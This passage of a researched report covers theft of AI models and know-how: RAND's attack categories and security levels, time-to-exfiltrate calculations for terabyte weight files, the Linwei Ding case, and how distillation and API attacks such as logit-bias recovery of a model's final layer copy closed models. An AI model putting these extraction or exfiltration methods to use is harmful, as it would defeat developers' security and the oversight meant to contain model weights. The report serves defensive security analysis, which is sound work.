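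A criminal could in principle sell stolen weights or demand a ransom for them, though this is an inference from what such groups do with other stolen data. A criminal who only wants an unmonitored model can already run an open one in private. Open models are therefore a good substitute for a stolen closed model, except on the hardest hacking tasks, where closed models are still well ahead.

An insider who already has access to the weights or the training methods has a high chance of stealing them successfully, and the potential losses are mostly personal: a career, company shares and possibly their freedom. Toner's point about researchers who take secrets to a new employer suggests that a better job can be enough of a motive. Insiders might also steal because of loyalty to another country, a grudge or pressure on a relative, but these motives are inferred from what is known about insiders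 in general.

### When a company's loss becomes a security matter

A developer that loses sales to a copy of its model suffers a private loss and can sue in civil court. The loss concerns the state if it also harms people outside the company.

One argument is that copying shortens the United States' lead. The three agencies say that systematic extraction threatens American technological leadership, and the letter accusing Alibaba says that distillation could help China match the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Just Security adds that American developers recover their investment by selling access, so a rival that copies their models' capabilities and gives them away leaves the developers with less money for the next model.

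A lead's value to the public depends on how people use it. The cyberdefenders who got Mythos 5 first could use the time to fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Copying the model during those weeks would reduce that protection. It is much harder to call a lead a security asset if it only lets a company charge higher prices.

Anthropic also argues that distillation weakens export controls, because a laboratory without enough chips can acquire capabilities it could not have trained alone. Outsiders who see its progress then wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. But Anthropic says in the same statement that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, and so strengthens the case for controlling them. Both effects can be real, but the more copying depends on chips, the less it helps a laboratory get around the controls. Just Security simply treats distillation as the latest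 workaround, after smuggling, front companies and rented computers abroad.

The remaining argument concerns armed forces. Just Security reports that the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, has documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 AI-related military contracts and found that China's policy of joining civilian and military development gives commercial technology a regular path into the armed forces. This is good evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese commercial AI. It doesn't show that any of those systems depends on capability taken from an American model, the link that matters most to the security case.

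### Does concentration make a target?

If three companies hold the most capable public models, copying from any one of them may be worth a state's effort. The alleged campaigns are consistent with this, since the agencies name Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets.

On the other hand, a few companies are easier to guard than many. An attacker needs only one success, and every additional company with an equally good model offers another chance. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of three companies loses them is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With ten companies it is 40%. But attackers can put more effort into each company when there are fewer. If that raises the risk for each of the three companies to 16%, the chance that at least one loses its weights is about 40% again.

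Three companies also have more than three places to guard, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their clouds too. Better-guarded servers do little against distillation, in which the copier queries the model as a customer. Defense One quotes the agencies' finding that Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers "to avoid single-point detection".

Releasing a model's weights removes the need to steal them, as supporters of open models can point out, but it also lets anyone get the model. For a downloader, p and s are both 1, and C is little more than the price of the hardware. A company that earns its money elsewhere may accept this, but a government that fears what a hostile army would do with the model is no safer, unless the army could have got something as good anyway.

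Developers of open models also have things to protect, such as their training data, methods and unreleased work. Thorbecke mentions a Reuters report that Beijing was considering restrictions on overseas access to China's most advanced models. Evidently the country that produces the leading open models also sees some value in keeping capability at home.

### Commercial interest and national security

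The companies that warn about extraction stand to lose a lot of money from it. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and filed publicly for a stock market listing in October, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The listing expert Jay Ritter said that the Alibaba affair could help Anthropic present itself as strategically important, but he expected investors to worry more about its future profits. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also quotes the analyst Harrison Rolfes, who was less concerned because American businesses do not yet trust the cheaper Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese firms' AI revenue is so far only about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined, though that comparison doesn't capture the pressure that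 free models put on prices.

Critics say such companies present their commercial interest as the national interest. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* argues that Anthropic's talk of safety hides a wish to control the technology. It points out that Anthropic refused to join the hundreds of companies that signed a July letter supporting open-weight models, and is lobbying for mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that he is not "advocating for a ban on open-weights models as a category". OpenAI and Google also sell closed models but signed the letter, so selling closed models cannot by itself explain Anthropic's refusal.

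Thorbecke thinks companies that trained on the work of writers and artists without asking are now trying to discredit Chinese competitors as "stolen goods". Musk made the same complaint when he called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

Just Security replies that the government's interest does not depend on whether the companies are innocent. Copyright holders can sue an American developer in an American court, but the Chinese laboratories allegedly used tens of thousands of false accounts and work in a country where commercial AI can reach the military. Anthropic can also point out that it gives up sales by staying out of China, for what it says are national security reasons. The security agencies have no shares to sell, but they say American technological leadership is also at risk, so they do not fully separate national security from commercial interests either.

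A company's warning about copying can be true even if the company profits from it. Its motive matters more when it proposes a remedy, because some remedies would help it even if nobody had copied anything. Fedasiuk argues that a general ban on distillation, for example, would protect two or three frontier laboratories and hurt every other developer. Penalties for running false accounts would apply only to the people who run them.

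## How could weights and know-how be stolen, and how well are they guarded?

The chance that a thief gets a closed model depends on who is trying and what the developer has done to stop them. The usual framework for matching attackers with defences comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories. For each method, RAND looked for evidence that somebody had used it against a real system, then asked the experts how feasible it would be for attackers with different resources.

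| Category | Methods | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Making a computer follow the attacker's commands through flaws in its software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Getting in with a real user's login |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeating the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a wrong setting, a second entrance or a less secure copy |
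| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking the AI software, or copying the model through its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching computers that have no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from planting a device to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a supplier of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, extorting or planting people |

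Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security won't protect the weights from a bribed employee, and guarding the main copy won't help if there is a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server. RAND found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders. They disagreed much more about spies' methods, and most were unsure how well the AI-specific attacks would work.

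### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into numbered classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level (SL) describes the protection needed against the class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor login, software updates and access logs |
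| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
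| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The dollar figures can overstate what a state attack costs. An intelligence agency that has already built its tools and networks can reuse them on the next target for much less. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year.

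That matters because SL4 should stop only "most" such operations. Even if a developer's defences stop 95% of them, a state that makes ten independent attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND defines SL5 even more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach this level. It also thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

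RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the fifth class of attacker. Some also wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

### Why a model in use is hard to guard

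Nobody could use a model whose weights were locked in a vault on a disconnected computer. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public API, and computers on another organisation's premises. Customers expect an API to be available at any hour, so the machines that run the model must be reachable from the internet, at least indirectly.

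There are also many such machines. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. With eight chips to a server, one working copy needs at least five servers. A company with millions of users has to run many copies at once, often in several data centres and on other companies' clouds.

Encryption protects a file in storage and as it moves between machines. But a chip ordinarily needs the decrypted weights to calculate an answer, so an attacker who controls the machine may be able to read them then. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware to protect data even while a program works on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for use at the scale needed.

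Employees also need access to the weights, since researchers test and retrain models and engineers make them run faster. Most of this work doesn't require reading the whole file, so RAND recommends that staff use restricted software that lets them run or adjust the model without copying it. The number of people with access then matters less, because a hundred people who can only use the weights are less dangerous than ten who can download them.

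### How a large file helps the defender

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get several terabytes out of the building or across a network. The time this takes is

T = 8S / r

where S is the size of the file in bytes, r is the rate of outgoing data in bits per second, and the 8 converts bytes to bits. For a file of 2.8 terabytes, the results are:

| Outgoing rate | Time to send the file |
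|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 37 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 6.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 26 days |

A developer that expects to notice a theft within a day would need to keep the outbound data rate below about 260 megabits per second to prevent the whole weight file from leaving before anyone notices.

Text takes up very little space, so a tight limit on outgoing data need not affect customers. If a group of servers running one copy of the model produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, it sends out only 0.32 megabits per second. At that rate, the file containing the model's weights would take more than two years to copy out. The limit has to apply to each group, however, because a thousand groups together send out 320 megabits per second, enough to carry the whole file in about 19 hours. The developer also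 has to move large files for legitimate reasons, for example when it installs a new model in another data centre.

These complications help explain why RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. RAND includes limits built into hardware at SL4, where it no longer trusts software alone to protect the most critical points. Limits on network traffic would not stop someone from carrying a storage device out the door, so RAND also calls for guards, searches and bans on personal devices.

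### What developers have promised

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. It designed the controls mainly to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. Its standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) requires protection against its third class of attacker, which includes insiders, so a company can meet Anthropic's standard without reaching SL3.

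Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that links its models' capabilities to precautions, refers to RAND's levels. The February 2025 version recommended the strongest protection for models that could automate AI research.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers of the most capable models to state which attackers their security should stop. These must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The code exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, so a developer's duty to guard a model can lapse within months as open models improve.

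Outsiders have little evidence for judging how far companies have kept these promises. Many of the experts RAND interviewed believed that organisations, including AI developers, already had many of the lower-level measures in place, but RAND did not inspect or grade individual companies. Developers have good reasons to keep security details private, but this means the public must rely mostly on what they say about their own security.

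### Which weights have leaked?

By 2024, RAND had counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time was irreversibly leaked. It cites reports on Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks happened after the developer had given copies of the weights to others, and neither required a break-in at the developer.

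The alleged distillation campaigns and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI did not involve weights. A confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights by a foreign state or criminal group would be far more serious, and RAND cites no case of this.

The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND reports that most campaigns by advanced attackers run for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

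### Why know-how is harder to contain

RAND published a follow-up report on methods two years later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems work better or more cheaply. An insight may concern how to build and train a model, how to improve it after the main training run, or how to run it efficiently.

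Such knowledge is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, the same chips can do roughly three times as much each year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8). A thief with the chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method can improve every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide one working model that will soon be out of date. A thief without those resources could still sell the method to a company that has them.

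Defences that work for weights work much less well for ideas. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. By the transfer formula, a 200-byte sentence describing a method would take less than two thousandths of a second to send, even at one megabit per second, and someone who knows the method could just as easily share it in casual conversation.

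According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties determine how hard an insight is to protect:

- A short, simple idea is easier to remember and repeat than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- The more employees need the idea for their work, the more people can leak it.
- An idea on paper, in code or in someone's memory is open to different kinds of theft.
- Outsiders can infer some methods from a model's speed, behaviour or published results, while others leave no visible trace.

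None of these properties depends on how valuable the idea is. The transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, can be explained in a conversation, so a developer can't assume that its most important secrets will also be its largest.

The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 methods of attack. Six are specific to insights, including learning secrets from former employees, drawing them out of current ones in conversation, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. The experts worried most about people. They rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, largely because these methods exploit careless staff or badly configured systems and take little skill. The company's own AI tools may also leak secrets, since a coding assistant with access to everything may reveal one team's secret to another.

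The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the work so that few people know the whole of it. At the second security level for insights, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments, staff monitoring and a ban on personal devices for research, and the fourth uses encryption to separate the compartments. At the fifth, all work on the most protected insights takes place at approved sites, with travel restrictions and possibly living quarters for staff.

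These rules would place a heavy burden on a research company. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects, and compartments keep those ideas apart. Strict rules could also drive people to competitors, and they would take what they know with them. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against states and that they were burdensome, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the burden for a given company. A developer can reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods.

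### The Linwei Ding case

In the best-documented theft of AI know-how, a Google employee stole confidential files but no model weights. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined the company in May 2019, copied the files from its network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* reports that the government counted more than 1,000 files and about 14,000 pages, and based its case on 105 documents.

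The documents described the computers on which Google trains and runs large models, including the design of its Tensor Processing Units (the AI chips that Google designs for itself), its systems built from graphics processors, and the network cards that connect machines at high speed. They also covered the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This infrastructure know-how would have been useful only to someone with the money and suppliers to build something similar.

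Ding was looking for work in China while he was copying the files. By June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, which Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* names as Rongshu. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop systems for training large models. He did not tell Google about either company, prosecutors said, and while he was in China an intern used his badge so that he appeared to be at the office. That November he presented Zhisuan in Beijing at an investor event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). A Zhisuan document from the same month mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned less than two weeks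 later.

#### From 14 convictions to seven

A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a maximum of 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for trade-secret theft, because it requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

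At the trial in San Francisco, Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not legally trade secrets because many of them were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. Engineers often need wide access to do their jobs, but here it gave Ding the files and his lawyers an argument. His lawyer also told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

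The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, and pointed to his application to a government programme in Shanghai that recruits technical talent. He wrote in the application that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts. He found too little evidence that Ding, while copying the files, knew or intended that China's government would benefit. Ding did not apply to the Shanghai programme until late 2023, months after the period of copying in the charges. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the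 judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Chhabria was harsher at the sentencing on 1 September, when he called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Prosecutors wanted 70 months in prison, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. The recommended maximum under the sentencing guidelines was six months, which the judge considered too lenient. He imposed one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding also has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

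Ding's case is strong evidence that an employee with legitimate access could take a large amount of valuable know-how over many months, but much weaker evidence that China gained anything. The jury did not need to find that anyone had built a computer from the documents, and Ding's lawyers said Zhisuan was defunct by the time of the sentencing. Ding falls into RAND's third class of attacker. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, so a company could have fully met that standard and still lost the files.

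#### Sanctions and appeals

The US State Department took a broader view of who was responsible. On 19 October 2026 it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three organisations linked to MiraclePlus. According to the Associated Press, the department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, and that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. The legal basis appears to be the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The department first used that law in February, against a Russian national and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

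MiraclePlus has much more to lose from the sanctions than a defunct start-up does. Its founder, Lu Qi, is a former Microsoft executive, and it has backed some of China's most promising young technology companies. The sanctions may freeze its American assets and restrict its banking. MiraclePlus denies that it ever invested in Zhisuan, says that Washington gave it no warning, and is trying to have the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Ding's presentation at its event shows that he had contact with the programme, but neither the presentation nor the State Department's account establishes whether the programme paid him.

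China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition" the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said the country's progress in AI came from long-term research, investment and open cooperation, and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

In the criminal case, the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction for theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

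## How does copying through a model's answers work, and how much does it transfer?

Distillation copies a closed model by training another model, the student, on the answers of the original, the teacher. The copier needs only an account, whereas stealing the model's weights requires getting into the developer's servers or recruiting someone who can. In published experiments, the share of the teacher's ability that the student gains ranges from about nine tenths to below zero, meaning the student ended up worse than it started.

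### The original method matches probabilities

In its original form, distillation needs the probabilities behind the teacher's answers. A neural network gives each possible output a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a version with an adjustable temperature T:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

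Here zᵢ is the score for option i and qᵢ is its probability. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together.

The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong options as well as the right one. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck", but a much larger one than it gives to "carrot". The student learns from such ratios which things resemble each other. These small probabilities barely affect training at a temperature of T = 1, so a higher temperature is used to raise them enough to have an effect.

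Training then minimises a loss with two parts:

L = α T² H(p, q) + (1 − α) H(y, q′)

where H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ

The first part of the loss compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q, both at temperature T, and is smallest when they are equal. The second part compares the correct answer y, when it is known, with the student's probabilities q′ at a temperature of 1. α sets the balance between the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the first. Raising the temperature shrinks the first part's training signal by a factor of about T², so that part is multiplied by T² to compensate.

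In a test on images of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at temperature T = 20, it made 74. In another run, the smaller network's training examples included no 3s. After a correction for its bias against the unseen digit, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for the other digits had evidently carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

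### What sampled text hides

*DistillGuard* (2026) notes that distillation through an API has to work from the output text alone, without the teacher's scores. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's open model Olmo 3, therefore prefers to call the practice training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

The copier writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and throws out the bad ones. Training then makes the stored answers more likely, token by token:

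L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

Suppose a teacher model is completing the sentence "Take this tablet with …" and can choose among three words. An untrained student model gives each word a probability of one third. Each training step changes the student's score for a word in proportion to the word's target probability minus the probability the student gives it.

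| Next word | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 2 | Change if the student sees the T = 1 probabilities | Change if it sees only the sampled word "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 70% | 54% | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| food | 25% | 32% | −0.08 | −0.33 |
| milk | 5% | 14% | −0.28 | −0.33 |

Training on the teacher's full probabilities lowers the student's probability for "milk" a lot and for "food" only slightly. Training on just the single sampled word lowers both by the same amount, even though the teacher assigns "food" five times the probability of "milk".

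The copier can recover the difference by asking repeatedly, because the average change over many samples equals the change from the full probabilities, but this is slow. If "milk" has a 5% probability, there is a 60% chance that ten answers never include it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In the digit experiment, useful information lay in probabilities as small as one in a million, and an option that rare would appear about once in a million paid requests. Large language models also choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, rather than three.

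Training on text still works because a real student has already trained on a vast amount of ordinary text, so it starts with sensible probabilities for "food" and "milk" rather than one third for each word. It still has to learn how the teacher approaches a task, and one long answer provides thousands of tokens to learn that from.

### What else a teacher can supply

A final answer such as "204" gives the student, the model being trained to copy, almost nothing to imitate, so copiers want the reasoning that led to it. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 3 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Training on final answers alone raised its score from 0.76% to 3.43%. Adding the visible reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52% and 55%. The starting score below 1% suggests that the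 student could not yet give answers in a gradable form, so part of the gain may come from learning the format. On MATH, a harder set, a student trained with the reasoning scored only 12–16%. Closed developers often show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace, and these results show that a student can still learn from a summary.

A teacher can also demonstrate long tasks. Each training example is then a trajectory, which *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines as a task description followed by alternating actions and observations. An action might be a command to open a file, and the observation is what the computer returns. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) shows that the teacher's private reasoning is not essential to this training. Its students, which were already good at single problems but weak on long tasks, trained on the teacher's actions with the reasoning left blank.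 Afterwards they followed the teacher's general approach but reasoned in their own way. A developer that hides its model's reasoning therefore still exposes a good deal through the model's actions.

Models also write exercises. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had language models turn questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks, each with a reference solution and automatic tests. A second model reviewed the tests, and the researchers kept a task only if its reference solution passed the tests on a real system. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after the release of Kimi K3, Lambert calls good prompts the hardest part of the process to obtain today.

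The remaining use is grading the student's own answers during reinforcement learning. A short program can check a sum but can't judge an essay or a research plan, which a strong model can score against written criteria. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude for this. Grading requires many requests. A single pass with sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 problems would take 160,000 gradings, more than all the exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

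However, a teacher can't supply the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. Lambert points out in Interconnects that generating these attempts takes most of the computing, and that another model's text can't replace them. In one method, the teacher corrects the student's attempts as the student makes them, and *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) applies this method to tasks with tools. But the method trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities, so it suits a developer with an open teacher much better than a customer of a closed one.

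### From exact copies to imitation

In 2016, researchers could copy some commercial models exactly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked services that returned a confidence value with each prediction. One common type of model, logistic regression, calculates its confidence p from a list of d input numbers x:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

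The copier knows the input x and the confidence value p that the model returns, so each query gives one equation in the unknown weights w and β. With d weights in w, plus β, there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are normally enough to find them. On Amazon's service, researchers perfectly copied a digit-recognition model in 70 seconds with 650 queries. Decision trees needed a different attack, and the researchers perfectly copied one on a service called BigML with 4,013 queries. They had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts. If a service returned only its prediction, without a confidence value, copying could take up to 100 times as many queries.

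Solving equations does not scale to a language model with billions of weights, but Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of such a model in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. This layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If h is 2,048, the scores for tens of thousands of tokens can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. After slightly more than 2,048 queries, each new list of scores is a combination of earlier lists. An attacker can find h from the point where this starts, and can use the same lists to recover the matrix up to an unknown linear transformation.

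OpenAI's API returned only the top few scores, but it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, which allowed the researchers to reconstruct the full list. They recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of the much larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. In Meta's smallest LLaMA model, the equivalent matrix has about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the total, so recovering all of it would still leave nearly all of the model unknown. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack.

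Other researchers tried to imitate a model's behaviour without copying it exactly. By early 2023, several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations collected from public websites. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

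On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, however, the 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models reproduced ChatGPT's confident tone and frequent use of lists, and crowd workers without expert knowledge missed the errors. When the researchers trained the same model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that resembled the test, it scored 27. Starting from a larger model helped much more than adding conversations, and the researchers concluded that most of a model's ability comes from its initial training on text.

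That conclusion has held up better than the paper's title. Students are much stronger now, so the same kind of training has more ability to draw on. Teachers also write out their reasoning, which ChatGPT seldom did in early 2023. Training sets have grown too. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the largest set Gudibande and colleagues used.

### A thousand reasoning traces

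Experiments are easier to compare if each result is a share of the gap that the student closed:

share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A student that reaches the teacher's score has closed 100%, and one that gets worse has a negative share.

The best-known case of transfer with little training is *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking for 59,000 questions, then kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. They trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-32B on these for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to end its reasoning raised the score to 56.7%. Gemini scored 60%, so training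 closed 70% of the gap between the two models, and the extra thinking time brought that to 90%.

The student model can't have learned much mathematics from 1,000 examples, especially as an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of them correct. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tested how much wrong answers matter. Students trained on traces with wrong answers scored only 3.2% lower than students trained on correct ones. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered scores far more. The students seem to have learned to check their steps and go back when one fails, and to have applied this to mathematics they already knew.

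Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, found that copying a model's reasoning reaches a limit on hard problems. They trained the same Qwen model on traces from DeepSeek's R1 and sorted the AIME problems into four levels of difficulty. On medium problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 90% after some 500 to 1,000 traces, regardless of which branch of mathematics the traces came from. On hard problems, small sets of traces raised accuracy to about 25%. More traces helped less and less, and accuracy levelled off near 65% even for a model trained on about a million. Models that had also gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, or could run code, did better.

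The hard problems have more steps, and the chance of a correct solution is roughly the product of the chances for each step. A student that gets each step right 90% of the time completes an eight-step solution 43% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes 92% of them. So a student can learn every technique in a solution and still fail most of the time because it isn't reliable enough at each step. Sun and colleagues also included a level of extremely hard problems, which nearly every model of early 2025, including the teacher, failed to solve. Those problems show little about distillation, since a teacher that can't solve a problem has no solution to pass on.

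The s1 team and Sun and colleagues disagree about whether the selection of training data matters more than the amount. The s1 team found that careful selection mattered a great deal, and that training on all 59,000 traces gave little improvement over training on the chosen 1,000. Sun and colleagues found that careful selection added about one point and that larger sets worked better. Both relied heavily on a competition with 30 problems, which is too few to settle the disagreement.

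### Why the student's own strength matters

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten student models on the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of the training data had long reasoning traces full of reflection and correction, and the other had short, direct solutions. These are the average scores of the Qwen students on five mathematics tests.

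| Student's size (billions of weights) | After long traces | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

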